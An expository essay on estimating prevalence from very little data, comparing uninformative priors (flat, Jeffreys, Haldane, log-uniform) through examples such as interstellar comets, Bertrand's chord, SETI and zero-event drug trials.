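# Estimating how common unknown things are: reasoning from ignorance and uninformative priors

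## Estimating how common something is when almost nothing is known

Prevalence is the share of a population that has some feature or, for events, the rate at which they occur. With a large sample, estimating it is mostly counting. But people also want estimates where there is hardly anything to count, such as the share of planets with life, the number of undiscovered species in a forest, or the risk of a side effect that no patient has reported. One old approach sets aside specific beliefs about the answer, spreads probability broadly over all the possible values, and uses the few available observations to narrow that spread. Thomas Bayes used this approach in a 1763 essay, as did Pierre-Simon Laplace half a century later. Statisticians and philosophers still disagree about whether a broad spread of probability expresses ignorance or is itself an opinion about the answer.

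### Three visitors from other stars

Suppose we want to estimate what share of the objects that enter the Solar System from outside it are active comets. In November 2026 astronomers knew of only three such objects (Villellas, 2026, *Objeto interestelar*). The first, 'Oumuamua, was found in 2017 and had neither the cloud of gas and dust (the coma) nor the tail of an active comet (Space Daily, 2026, *In 2017, the first confirmed visitor from another star system tumbled through*). Borisov, found in 2019, and 3I/ATLAS, found in 2025, were plainly comets. ESO's *Older than the Sun* describes 3I/ATLAS as the brightest interstellar object anyone has seen.

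The raw count gives two thirds, but few people would have much confidence in that figure. The same method gave zero after 'Oumuamua alone and one half after Borisov.

If the true share of comets is p, the probability that exactly two objects out of three are comets is 3p²(1−p). This is the likelihood, meaning the probability of the observed data for each possible value of p. It is 44% if p is two thirds, 38% if p is one half, 24% if p is nine tenths and 3% if p is one tenth. So the data slightly favour the middle and upper values.

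Those percentages are probabilities of the data, given a share. The question was about the probability of a share, given the data. Calculating that with Bayes' theorem requires a prior, which is the probability distribution that someone gives to the unknown quantity before using the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution after taking the data into account. Without a prior, a statistician can still report a 95% confidence interval, which comes from a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated uses. The interval is useful, but it does not give a probability that most interstellar objects are comets.

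### The beta-binomial model and Laplace's rule

The most convenient priors for an unknown share p belong to the beta family. A Beta(a, b) prior has a density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1−p)ᵇ⁻¹, where a and b are positive numbers that set its shape. If k of n trials come out positive, the likelihood is proportional to pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a+k, b+n−k), and its mean is (a+k)/(a+b+n). Statisticians call this the beta-binomial model. The prior works like a set of imaginary earlier observations, with a positives and b negatives, so a handful of real trials outweighs a prior with a+b = 2 but barely changes the estimate when a+b = 1,000.

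For someone who claims to know nothing, the traditional choice of a and b rests on the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities when there is no reason to choose between them. Applied to a share p, the principle suggests a flat prior, Beta(1, 1), which gives equal weight to intervals of equal length.

Laplace's rule of succession follows directly. The probability that the next trial comes out positive is the average of p over the posterior:

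∫pᵏ⁺¹(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp ÷ ∫pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The top integral equals (k+1)!(n−k)!/(n+2)! and the bottom one k!(n−k)!/(n+1)!. Nearly everything cancels, which leaves (k+1)/(n+2).

For the interstellar objects, with k = 2 and n = 3, the rule gives a probability of 3/5 that the next one is an active comet. The full posterior, Beta(3, 2), puts 95% of its weight on comet shares between about 19% and 93%, and gives a 69% probability that comets are the majority. The rule's successive estimates are also more sensible than those from the raw count: 1/2 before any discovery, 1/3 after 'Oumuamua, 1/2 after Borisov, and 3/5 now.

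A second argument also leads to the flat prior, and it may be the one Bayes had in mind. In *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, a survey of default priors, Kass and Wasserman (1996) report the historian Stephen Stigler's reading of the 1763 essay. On that reading, Bayes started from the count of successes, which people can observe, and assumed that every possible count was equally likely in advance. With three objects, zero, one, two and three comets would each have probability 1/4. Requiring this for every number of trials forces the prior on p to be flat. Stating the assumption in terms of counts makes it easier to inspect, since most people have firmer views about counts of comets than about densities over p.

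### What the rule assumes about the trials

Laplace's rule uses only the totals k and n, so it assumes that the trials are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Under the flat prior, the actual sequence (inactive, comet, comet) has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12, the same as the sequence (comet, comet, inactive), which has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Exchangeable trials need not be independent. Each comet is evidence about p, so it raises the probability that the next object will be a comet.

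The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of yes-or-no trials as exchangeable reasons as if the trials had a fixed but unknown share of yeses, with a prior over that share. Exchangeability therefore justifies every part of the beta-binomial model except the choice of prior.

The assumption is shaky for interstellar objects. A coma reflects sunlight, so an active comet is easier to spot than a bare body of the same size. As telescopes improve, later discoveries will probably include more faint, inactive objects. An astronomer who believes this should not treat the third object and the three-hundredth as interchangeable. Comets may also make up a different share of the objects astronomers detect than of all those that pass by.

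### The case for leaving specific beliefs out

In 2006 the journal *Bayesian Analysis* published a debate on where priors should come from. Berger (2006), in *The case for objective Bayesian analysis*, defended default priors generated by formal rules. Goldstein (2006), in *Subjective Bayesian Analysis*, defended priors that state what the analyst or an expert actually believes. In an earlier workshop version of his paper (2004), Berger concedes that no data analysis is free of subjective choices, but he still uses "objective" for priors that reflect a lack of subjective information.

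Part of the argument for uninformative priors is that scientists who disagree about a question can still share a calculation that doesn't favor any of their views. Drug regulators have a greater need for this, since most of the scientists with an opinion about a new drug work for the company that makes it. Berger calls this social argument both the heart and the superficiality of the objective position.

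The argument about bias is stronger, because people asked to state a prior tend to understate their uncertainty. Berger worked on a fuel-economy model with roughly 3,000 unknown quantities. There was effectively no data for some of them, so the team had to ask engineers for priors. The engineers knew statistics and received extensive training, but their first attempts were so overconfident that two experts' distributions almost never overlapped. Experts can also supply only a few features of a prior, perhaps a median and a range. The analyst chooses the rest of the curve for convenience, and that choice can affect the answer too.

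The episode also supports the opposite conclusion. The team used default priors for the great majority of the quantities, but where data were missing they relied on the engineers' judgement instead, even though it was expensive and unreliable.

Berger and the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman also tested a default prior on a medical problem, estimating the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease. That probability depends on three unknown shares: the prevalence of the disease, the rate of positive tests among the sick, and the rate among the healthy. They gave each one the Jeffreys prior, which for a share is Beta(½, ½). In simulations with samples of 20 for each share, the resulting 95% intervals missed the true value between 4.7% and 5.6% of the time across the three settings Berger tabulates, close to the intended 5%. One classical method was far too cautious in one setting,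 missing only 0.2% of the time, but two classical methods came closer to 5% than the Jeffreys intervals did in another. No share in the table was below one in ten, so the results provide little evidence about how well the method works for rare things.

The last argument is that the choice of prior stops mattering with enough data. In the beta-binomial model, this follows from the formula because a and b stay fixed while k and n grow.

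### The case against throwing knowledge away

Suppose someone rides a new bus route three times without a crash. Laplace's rule, with k = 0 crashes in n = 3 rides, puts the probability of a crash on the fourth ride at 1/5. The arithmetic is correct, but the estimate is implausibly high because it leaves out everything the rider already knew about buses.

The main subjectivist objection is that a flat prior can ignore what people already know. It treats a crash rate below 1% as no more likely than one between 50% and 51%, which is a strong and false claim about buses. If a prior is supposed to describe what someone knows before seeing the data, leaving out relevant knowledge makes the description wrong, even if the prior is called neutral. Goldstein goes further and argues that the subjectivist approach is the only feasible one for many important practical problems.

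Some commentators were blunter. O'Hagan (2006), in *Science, subjectivity and software*, called objective Bayesian methods a "dangerous heresy", though he admitted the language was deliberately inflammatory. Fienberg (2006), in *Does it make sense to be an "objective Bayesian"?*, wrote of a "fruitless search for the objective prior".

The two sides are closer than they sound. In a 2006 rejoinder, Berger admitted that he had taken a position perhaps more extreme than his honest one for the sake of debate, and he found little to disagree with in Goldstein's paper. Kass (2006), in *Kinds of Bayesians*, thought the two would very likely reach similar conclusions from the same data. That is reassuring when there is a decent amount of data, but much less so with three comets or none.

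Gelman (2006), in a blog post on Berger's paper, takes a middle position. He prefers priors that are vague but still genuine probability distributions, possibly with a little information built in, along with checks of whether the model fits. For the bus, a prior that rules out routes where one ride in five ends in a crash would be enough.

### Defaults as conventions

Kass and Wasserman distinguish two interpretations of default priors. In the first, a default prior formally represents knowing nothing. In the second, no unique prior represents ignorance, and people choose defaults by agreement, as they do units of length and weight. This lets people use a default prior without claiming that it describes ignorance. Kass and Wasserman trace this idea to the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who suggested that an international body could choose among equally good priors. They report that by 1996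 statisticians had mostly moved to the second view and rarely claimed that any prior was truly uninformative.

One reason for the shift is that the principle of indifference gives different answers depending on how someone lists the possibilities. Kass and Wasserman borrow Glenn Shafer's example of whether there is life around the star Sirius. Indifference gives life a probability of 1/2 if the possibilities are life and no life, but 1/3 if they are life, planets without life, and no planets. Kass and Wasserman do not think this causes much trouble in practice, because scientific judgement usually leads to a sensible list. Their reply is reasonable, but it relies on the kind of judgement that the principle was supposed to replace.

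Kass and Wasserman conclude that default priors are reasonable when the sample is large, but that it is dangerous to trust any of them when the sample is small relative to the number of quantities being estimated. Estimates made from near-ignorance almost always rely on such small samples.

### Changing the prior

The practical test is to try other reasonable priors and see whether the estimate changes. The table does this for the interstellar objects and for an imaginary future catalogue with the same proportion of comets. Two of the priors are defaults, and the other two represent imaginary astronomers with firm expectations, each given the weight of ten earlier observations.

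| Prior | Expected share of comets before any data | After 2 of 3 | After 200 of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 63% | 67% |
| Expects comets, Beta(9, 1) | 90% | 85% | 67% |
| Expects inactive bodies, Beta(1, 9) | 10% | 23% | 65% |

With 300 objects, the four answers are nearly the same. With three, they range from 23% to 85%, so the estimate depends mostly on the prior. Someone who compared only the two default priors would have missed this, because those give 60% and 63%. Kass and Wasserman warn that comparing two defaults may reveal more about the defaults than about the data. They say the only fully reliable way to learn how an informative prior would affect the answer is to try one.

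Somebody still has to decide which priors are reasonable. If astronomers had good reason to rule out the last row, the range after three objects would shrink to between 60% and 85%, and that reason would affect the result more than the three observations.

Agreement across priors can also be misleading when the likelihood is wrong. Suppose active comets are twice as easy to detect as inactive bodies. Then 200 comets among 300 detections would imply a true share of about 50%, and all four rows of the table would be wrong.

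## The cube factory and the unknown chemical: choosing the scale of ignorance

Before seeing any data, a person with a flat prior on the share p gives a 1% chance to the share being below 1%. Someone who knows just as little might instead give equal weight to each factor of ten from one in a million up to one, which makes that chance 67%. They have the same information but spread their probability evenly over different scales. For rare things, the choice of scale can matter more than the first few observations.

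### The cube factory

In *Laws and Symmetry* (1989), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the problem with a factory that makes iron cubes with edges of up to 2 centimetres. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* has a version with easier numbers, in which the sides are between 0 and 1 foot long. We know nothing else about the factory. What is the probability that a cube has a side of at most half a foot?

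If we treat all side lengths between 0 and 1 foot as equally likely, the probability that a cube's side is at most half a foot is 1/2. But we could describe the same cubes by the area of a face, which lies between 0 and 1 square foot. A cube with a half-foot side has a face of 1/4 of a square foot, so treating all areas as equally likely gives 1/4. The cube's volume is 1/8 of a cubic foot, so treating all volumes as equally likely gives 1/8.

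A flat prior on the kth power of the length gives (1/2)ᵏ, so we can get any answer strictly between 0 and 1 by choosing k. A prior that is flat over volume strongly favours large cubes, because its density over length is proportional to the square of the length, but nobody who adopted it would think they were expressing an opinion about large cubes.

In the example of life around Sirius, the trouble came from how someone listed the possibilities, and a scientist could at least argue for one list over another. It is harder to argue for one measure of a cube over another, since length, area and volume are all good ways to describe it.

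### Bertrand's chord and Jaynes's straws

The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published the original paradoxes of this kind in 1889. In the best known, someone draws a chord of a circle at random, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle. This happens exactly when the chord's midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. The probability is 1/2 if we are indifferent over that distance, 1/3 if we are indifferent over where the chord's ends fall on the rim, and 1/4 if we are indifferent over where the midpoint falls within the circle's area, because a circle with half the radius has a quarter of the area.

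Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed, and most later writers agreed. Van Fraassen points out that this reply gives up the principle of indifference, because the principle was meant to supply an answer when a problem is incompletely described.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, tried to defend the principle of indifference. He imagined throwing long straws at a circle on the floor, and noticed that Bertrand's question does not specify the circle's size or exact position. If the question has a definite answer, he argued, that answer cannot depend on either. Two people with the same information should assign the same probabilities, even if one person's circle is slightly smaller or slightly further to the left.

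For the same rule to hold on circles of every size, the probability that the chord's midpoint lies within a fraction u of the radius from the centre must have the form u^q, for some positive number q. The answer to Bertrand's question is then (1/2)^q. Indifference over the rim does not have this form, which eliminates 1/3. Indifference over distance has q = 1 and indifference over area has q = 2, so both remain possible. Jaynes then moved the circle sideways and showed that only q = 1 gives the same rule in both positions, so the answer is 1/2.

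Jaynes also tested this experimentally with a colleague, Charles Tyler. They stood over a 5-inch circle and threw broom straws until 128 had landed across it, and the chord lengths matched the prediction closely. A thrower would need skill to produce a different pattern, because the distributions would have to differ between circles a few inches apart.

The experiment supports Jaynes's answer for thrown straws, but someone who spins a pointer twice to pick two points on the rim will get 1/3. In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, Drory (2015) showed that the same symmetries can produce each of Bertrand's answers, depending on how the chord is selected. Drory also described a simple experiment whose result agrees with a symmetry argument but differs from Jaynes's solution. So the symmetries work once we have the missing information, which is how the chord is selected.

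Philosophers and physicists are still arguing about this. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, Shackel holds that there are only two strategies for solving the paradox, and takes Jaynes as the main example of the one that tries to show the problem is well posed. *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, a reply to a later book by Shackel, appeared in November 2026. A less ambitious position is that indifference narrows the options without choosing one. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that if indifference requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference, every number from 0 to 1 is an acceptable answer to Bertrand's question.

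### Giving each factor of ten equal weight

Jaynes had set out the general method five years earlier, in *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968). He asks which changes to a problem would leave an ignorant person exactly as ignorant, then looks for a prior that those changes do not alter. If the unknown is a position and we have no idea where zero should be, shifting the scale should make no difference, which leads to a flat prior.

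A rate is different, because it has a natural zero but often no natural unit. Suppose two people count the same random events with watches that run at different speeds, so that a rate λ on the first watch is qλ on the second. If their priors express the same belief, the first person's density f must satisfy f(λ) = q × g(qλ), where g is the second person's density. If both are completely ignorant of the time scale, f and g must also be the same function, so f(λ) = q × f(qλ) for every q. Setting λ = 1 gives f(q) = f(1)/q, so the density is proportional to 1/λ.

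This density gives the range from a to b a weight of log(b/a), so 1 to 10 gets the same weight as 10 to 100. This is the log-uniform prior, which Harold Jeffreys had already suggested for positive quantities. Some texts, including *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018), call it a "Jeffreys prior". The name is confusing because Beta(½, ½), the Jeffreys prior for a share, comes from a different calculation.

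The log-uniform prior seems to solve the cube factory problem completely. Van Fraassen takes cubes with sides between 1 and 3 units and asks for the probability that the side is at most 2. Under this prior, the probability is log 2/log 3, or 63.1%. In terms of face area, the range is 1 to 9 square units and the cutoff is 4, so the probability is log 4/log 9, which is also 63.1%. The answers match because squaring the length doubles both logarithms, and the factor of two cancels.

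But van Fraassen had to change the range to get this result. The log-uniform prior gives infinite weight to the values between zero and any positive number, so we can't use it for cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot without choosing a smallest side. If the smallest side is a tenth of a foot, the probability of a side of at most half a foot is 70%. If it is a thousandth of a foot, the probability is 90%, and if it is a millionth, 95%. We no longer have to choose between length and volume, but our choice of lower limit affects the answer just as much.

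The method also fails on a puzzle from the mathematician Richard von Mises. A glass holds 10 cc of water and wine, with at least 1 cc of each. What is the probability that at least 5 cc is water? Van Fraassen credits the philosopher Peter Milne with showing that the answer depends on which quantity gets the log-uniform prior. A log-uniform prior on the amount of water gives log(9/5)/log 9, or 27%. A log-uniform prior on the ratio of wine to water, which runs from 1/9 to 9, gives 50%. Jaynes admitted in 1973 that he did not see how to apply his method to a close variant of this puzzle. He suspected that the problem has too many symmetries for any prior to satisfy them all.

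### The Jeffreys prior

Jeffreys's other idea was to calculate the scale from the likelihood. For a share p, let x be 1 if a trial comes out positive and 0 if it doesn't. The log of the likelihood for one trial is x log p + (1−x) log(1−p). Its slope with respect to p is

x/p − (1−x)/(1−p) = (x−p)/(p(1−p)).

The Fisher information is the average of this slope squared, and it measures how well one observation distinguishes p from nearby values. The average of (x−p)² is the variance of x, which is p(1−p). Dividing by p²(1−p)² gives

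I(p) = 1/(p(1−p)).

The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so for a share p it is proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), which is the Beta(½, ½) distribution. It gives extra weight to shares near 0 and 1, where a sample of a given size can detect smaller differences. For example, telling 1% from 2% takes far fewer trials than telling 50% from 51%.

We can replace the share p with another quantity φ that carries the same information, such as the odds. By the chain rule, the slope with respect to φ is the old slope times dp/dφ. The Fisher information is the average squared slope, so I(φ) = I(p) × (dp/dφ)². Taking square roots gives √I(φ) = √I(p) × |dp/dφ|. Probability densities change by the same factor when we change the variable, so calculating the prior from φ gives the same distribution as calculating it from p and then converting.

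For example, the Jeffreys prior on p gives a probability of 1/3 that the share is below one quarter. Applying the same rule to the odds, o = p/(1−p), gives a density proportional to 1/(√o(1+o)). A share below one quarter means odds below 1/3, and the probability of that is also 1/3. Using a flat prior on each scale would not give matching answers.

However, the calculation requires a likelihood, and the cube factory problem doesn't specify one. Suppose we plan to measure the cubes with a ruler whose typical error is the same at every length. The Fisher information is then constant, so the Jeffreys prior is flat over length and the answer is 1/2. If we instead plan to weigh the same cubes on a balance with a constant error, the prior is flat over weight, and therefore over volume, and the answer is 1/8.

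The same thing happens with interstellar objects. Beta(½, ½) is the Jeffreys prior if astronomers fix the number of objects in advance. If they instead plan to stop at the second comet, the Fisher information is proportional to 1/(p²(1−p)), so the Jeffreys prior is proportional to 1/(p√(1−p)). The record, an inactive body followed by two comets, fits either plan. The expected share of comets is 63% under the first plan and 57% under the second. The difference is small, but it is odd for an estimate of this share to depend on when astronomers planned to stop looking.

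### Maximum entropy and a bag of 100 balls

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Jaynes proposed choosing the distribution with the highest entropy among those that agree with what we know. If we know only the list, the probabilities are equal, as under the principle of indifference. If we also know an average, the method moves the probabilities away from equal only as far as needed to match it. For a die whose long-run average is 4.5 instead of 3.5, it gives about 5% to a one and 35% to a six, with the other faces in between.

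Maximum entropy is useful when the list of possibilities is clear, but it doesn't choose a scale for a continuous quantity. Jaynes explains that the entropy of a continuous distribution makes sense only relative to an underlying measure of size. If we know nothing except the range, the maximum-entropy distribution is that measure. To apply the method to the cube factory, we would already have to know whether to measure size by length or by volume.

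Even with a clear list, the choice of list can drastically change the answer. Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, each red or blue. We draw 99 of them and all are red. What is the probability that the last one is red?

There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to colour the 100 balls red or blue, and maximum entropy over these colourings makes them all equally likely. After 99 red draws, only two colourings remain possible, one for each colour of the last ball. The probability that the last ball is red is still 1/2, so the draws give no information about it. The same would be true after drawing 999,999 red balls from a million.

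After 99 red draws, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 100/101 that the last ball is red. As in Stigler's reading of Bayes, it treats every *number* of red balls as equally likely and divides each number's probability equally among the colourings with that number. The all-red colouring is the only one with 100 red balls, so it gets the full 1/101. There are 100 colourings with exactly one blue ball, so the one in which the last ball is blue gets 1/10,100. Only these two colourings fit the 99 red draws, so the odds are 100 to 1 in favour of red.

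Being indifferent over colourings implies a very confident opinion about the share of red balls, even though it may look like the humbler choice. Before anyone draws a ball, it gives a 96% probability that the bag contains between 40 and 60 red ones, and a probability of less than one in 10³⁰ that all are red.

A defender of maximum entropy can fairly reply that we feel sure about the last ball only because we assume that some common process coloured them all, and that we should have included this information. Jaynes also saw it as a strength that the method assumes no connection between trials unless the information contains one. But the method then can't supply the assumption we most need for estimating prevalence, which is the one that lets us use a sample to learn about cases we haven't seen.

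The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced the same choice when he tried to build a logic of induction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his preferred weighting gives equal probability to each count and therefore allows learning. He later generalised it to a family of rules, each with a setting for how much weight observations get, and critics objected that any setting was arbitrary.

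### The unknown chemical

Jaynes also argued against Laplace's rule in his 1968 paper. A chemist finds a jar of an unknown compound and has no idea whether it dissolves in water. When one small sample dissolves, the chemist immediately concludes that the rest will too, but Laplace's rule gives only a 2/3 probability that the next sample will dissolve and a negligible probability that all of them will.

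*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (Kipping and Lewis, 2024) retells the unknown chemical example with a long row of beakers of water on a laboratory bench. The compound should dissolve in nearly all of them or in hardly any. It would dissolve in about half only if the small differences in temperature and pressure across the room straddled the exact point at which it starts to dissolve, which would be a strange coincidence. The paper added the beakers to the example, and they make it easier to see why a prior might put most of its weight near 0 and 1.

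Jaynes derived such a prior by imagining a large population of people who hold different beliefs about the probability of success, p, because they have read conflicting newspapers. Everyone then receives the same new piece of evidence. The evidence multiplies each person's odds by the same number, by Bayes' theorem, so it shifts everyone's log-odds, log(p/(1−p)), by the same amount. Jaynes defined total confusion as a state in which such a shift leaves the distribution of beliefs unchanged. The only distribution that no shift can change is flat over the log-odds. The slope of the log-odds with respect to p is 1/(p(1−p)), so the density over p is proportional to 1/(p(1−p)).

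This is the Haldane prior, which the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published in 1932. According to *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015), he justified priors that are not flat by appealing to real scientific information, not to total confusion.

Kipping and Lewis write that Jaynes proposed F^(−1/2) × (1−F)^(−1/2) for the share F of beakers, and they call it the "Jaynes prior". This formula is the Jeffreys prior, but Jaynes's paper has exponents of −1, which give the Haldane prior. His posterior after r successes in n trials confirms this, since it is proportional to p^(r−1) × (1−p)^(n−r−1), and the Jeffreys prior would have given exponents of r−½ and n−r−½. Terenin and Draper (2017), in *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions*, also list the Haldane prior among the successes of Jaynes's method.

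The two formulas have a similar bowl shape but behave quite differently. The table compares them with the flat prior, using the scales in *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013). The Haldane prior is improper, so the table cuts it off at one in a million from each end.

| Prior | Scale on which it is flat | Chance that the share is between 10% and 90% | Chance of a second success after one success |
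|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | p | 80% | 67% |
| Jeffreys | arcsin(2p−1) | 59% | 75% |
| Haldane, cut off | log(p/(1−p)) | 16% | 93% |

Without the cut-off, the Haldane prior makes the next success certain after a single success. Jaynes saw this as an accurate description of how chemists reason, but *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* calls such predictions "unacceptably overconfident". For example, after 'Oumuamua, an astronomer using the prior without the cut-off would have given the next interstellar object zero chance of being an active comet, but that object, Borisov, was one.

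Once both outcomes have occurred, the problem goes away, and the posterior mean under the Haldane prior is r/n, the observed share of successes. After exactly one success and one failure, the posterior is flat. So Jaynes interpreted Laplace's flat prior as the view of someone who already knows that both outcomes are possible, and the Haldane prior as the view of someone who doesn't know that.

The chemist knows that samples of one compound tend to behave alike, though, so she isn't totally ignorant. That knowledge is why one test seems to be enough. A biologist who finds that one animal in a forest is female doesn't conclude that they all are. The Haldane prior suits the chemical, but anyone who applies it to an unfamiliar subject first has to argue that the cases are as similar as samples of one compound.

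### From beakers to extraterrestrial technology

Kipping and Lewis replace the beakers with places where a technological species could live, which they call seats. A seat could be a planet, a star system or a volume of space. New species arise in empty seats at some average rate, and existing ones die out at another. When the two balance,

(empty seats) × (birth rate) = (occupied seats) × (death rate).

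Let F be the share of seats occupied and λ the birth rate divided by the death rate. Then (1−F)λ = F, which rearranges to F = λ/(1+λ). If λ is one, half the seats are occupied. If it is a thousand, nearly all are, and if it is a thousandth, about one in a thousand is.

Nobody knows λ, even to within many orders of magnitude, so Kipping and Lewis give it a log-uniform prior between two limits. In their model, λ = F/(1−F), the odds that a seat is occupied. A log-uniform prior on λ is therefore flat over the log-odds of F, which makes the density of F proportional to 1/(F(1−F)), as with Jaynes's newspaper readers. This Haldane prior follows from both the model and the log-uniform prior, and the two limits make it proper. With limits of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10¹⁰, there is an 80% chance that fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the seats are occupied.

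They use this to argue against optimism about SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. A nearly full galaxy seems to conflict with what we see and with Earth's lack of technology for almost all of its history. That leaves values of λ of about one or less. Modern surveys examine roughly 1,000 to 10,000 targets, so to expect a detection we need λ to be well above 10⁻⁴. Optimists therefore need λ to fall in a narrow range between about 10⁻⁴ and 1, although it could be far smaller. If λ were 10⁻³⁰, searching every star in the galaxy would still have only about a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of success.

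The chance that λ is in the corridor depends on the lower limit for λ. If we accept that λ is at most one and use the log-uniform prior, a lower limit of 10⁻¹⁰ gives a 40% chance, 10⁻³⁰ gives 13%, and 10⁻¹⁰⁰ gives 4%. Kipping and Lewis say that no sensible lower limit exists at present, and they treat this as the core of their case. But if nobody knows the limit, somebody has to choose it, as with the size of the smallest cube. Since a low enough choice can make the chance as small as we like, the pessimism comes from the prior.

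The result also depends on using the Haldane prior. Under the Jeffreys prior on F, with the same restriction on λ, the chance of being in the corridor is about 99%. In an appendix, Kipping and Lewis derive the strange-looking prior on λ that would lead to the Jeffreys prior, and say they see no clear justification for preferring it. They may be right, but their conclusion then depends on the log-uniform prior and not on the bowl shape that the beaker story supports.

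They justify the log-uniform prior by saying that λ is a scale parameter, but this is doubtful. Jaynes's argument about the watches applies to a rate when we don't know the time scale. Here λ is one rate divided by another, so switching to a faster watch changes both rates by the same factor and leaves λ unchanged. Ignorance about the time scale therefore does not restrict the prior for λ. Jaynes noted that when a problem has too few symmetries, part of the prior remains undetermined. One could still defend the log-uniform prior from biology rather than from ignorance, because the birth rate depends on biological steps whose probabilities might be tiny.

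The premise that the galaxy is not nearly full has some support, but Kipping and Lewis describe past searches as badly incomplete. They also acknowledge a selection effect. If expanding civilisations fill most of the universe, new species like ours could arise only in the regions they haven't reached, so our surroundings would look empty even then.

The balance between births and deaths is also an assumption. Kipping and Lewis show that the population settles after a few multiples of 1/(birth rate + death rate). This takes little time if civilisations are short-lived compared with the age of the universe. If they last for billions of years and rarely arise, the galaxy may still be filling up. And if they spread to other stars, the birth rate rises with the number of occupied seats. λ then depends on F, so it is hard to treat λ as a fixed unknown with its own prior.

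Kipping and Lewis still think SETI deserves funding, and they do not extend their pessimism to life in general. They think our observations are compatible with both a universe crowded with simple life and one nearly empty of it.

### Arguing about the added assumption

A theorem in Sassoli de Bianchi's *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026) suggests that no more sophisticated form of indifference will remove the need for a choice. Every way of applying indifference to Bertrand's chords, even averaging over all the ways of selecting them, depends on some notion of size that has to come from elsewhere. Some critics conclude that a completely ignorant person should use a range of probabilities, or no probabilities at all.

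The repairs are still useful because each one replaces a vague claim of ignorance with an assumption that people can dispute. Someone who uses the log-uniform prior has to claim that the unit doesn't matter and name the smallest and largest values worth considering. Someone who uses the Jeffreys prior has to commit to a way of collecting the data. Someone who uses maximum entropy has to list the possibilities, and anyone who reads the list for the bag of balls can see that it rules out learning.

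Some of these assumptions can be checked. A visitor to the cube factory could ask whether the machine cuts to a length or pours a measured volume of iron. A chemist could look up a few thousand compounds and see how many dissolve almost always, almost never, or only under some conditions. There is no such record for extraterrestrial technology, and Kipping and Lewis say it is difficult to imagine how anything other than a detection could put a lower limit on λ.

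## When nothing has been found yet: drug trials, planet surveys and years without disaster

A search that finds nothing is evidence that the thing it looked for is not common, because otherwise it would probably have found something. It is much less useful for distinguishing between small prevalences, where the prior can determine the estimate no matter how long the search goes on. Doctors often face this problem because many drug trials end without any cases of a feared side effect.

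### The rule of three

Suppose n patients take a new drug and none of them has a particular side effect. If each patient has the same risk p, independently of the others, the probability of this result is (1−p)ⁿ. To get an upper limit on the risk, we can look for the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1−p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logs gives n × log(1−p) = −2.996. When p is small, log(1−p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons who report series of operations without a death or a complication, as long as the series has more than 30 patients. After 60 operations without a complication, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above 5% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 4%.

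Drug regulators use the rule too. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article for people who monitor drug safety, regulators require it for side effects that did not appear in the trials. Their guidance also recommends it for side effects that people report only after the drug goes on sale, but using it there can make a rare reaction look common. If 300 people took part in the trials, the rule gives 1%, even if the reaction later affects only a handful of people among millions.

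Readers can easily mistake the rule of three's upper limit for an estimate of the risk. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) revisit an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand's 1983 article on the rule. Radiologists have long used a contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. They try a new agent on 167 patients, and none has a serious reaction. The rule gives a limit of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. But if the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of the 167 patients reacted. The trial is therefore very weak evidence that the new agent is safer, and no evidence that it is riskier.

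### Zero positives in 20

In the beta-binomial model, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes a Beta(a, b+n) posterior after n trials with no positives, and the posterior mean is a/(a+b+n). The table shows the results for 20 patients, none of whom had the side effect.

| Prior | Posterior | Posterior mean | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Beta(1, 21) | 1/22 = 4.5% | 13.3% |
| Jeffreys | Beta(½, 20½) | 0.5/21 = 2.4% | 9.0% |
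| Haldane | None | None | None |

The Haldane prior fails because its posterior is not a probability distribution. Multiplying 1/(p(1−p)) by the likelihood (1−p)²⁰ gives (1−p)¹⁹/p. Near zero this behaves like 1/p, which has infinite total weight on any interval that reaches zero, so we can't rescale it to add up to 1. More patients without the side effect won't help, because their results are almost certain if the risk is close to zero. A single patient with the side effect would multiply the density by p, which would remove the problem near zero.

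We could cut off the Haldane prior at some smallest risk, but then the answer depends on the cut-off. The posterior mean is about 1.5% if the smallest risk is one in a thousand, 0.5% if it is one in a million, and 0.3% if it is one in a billion.

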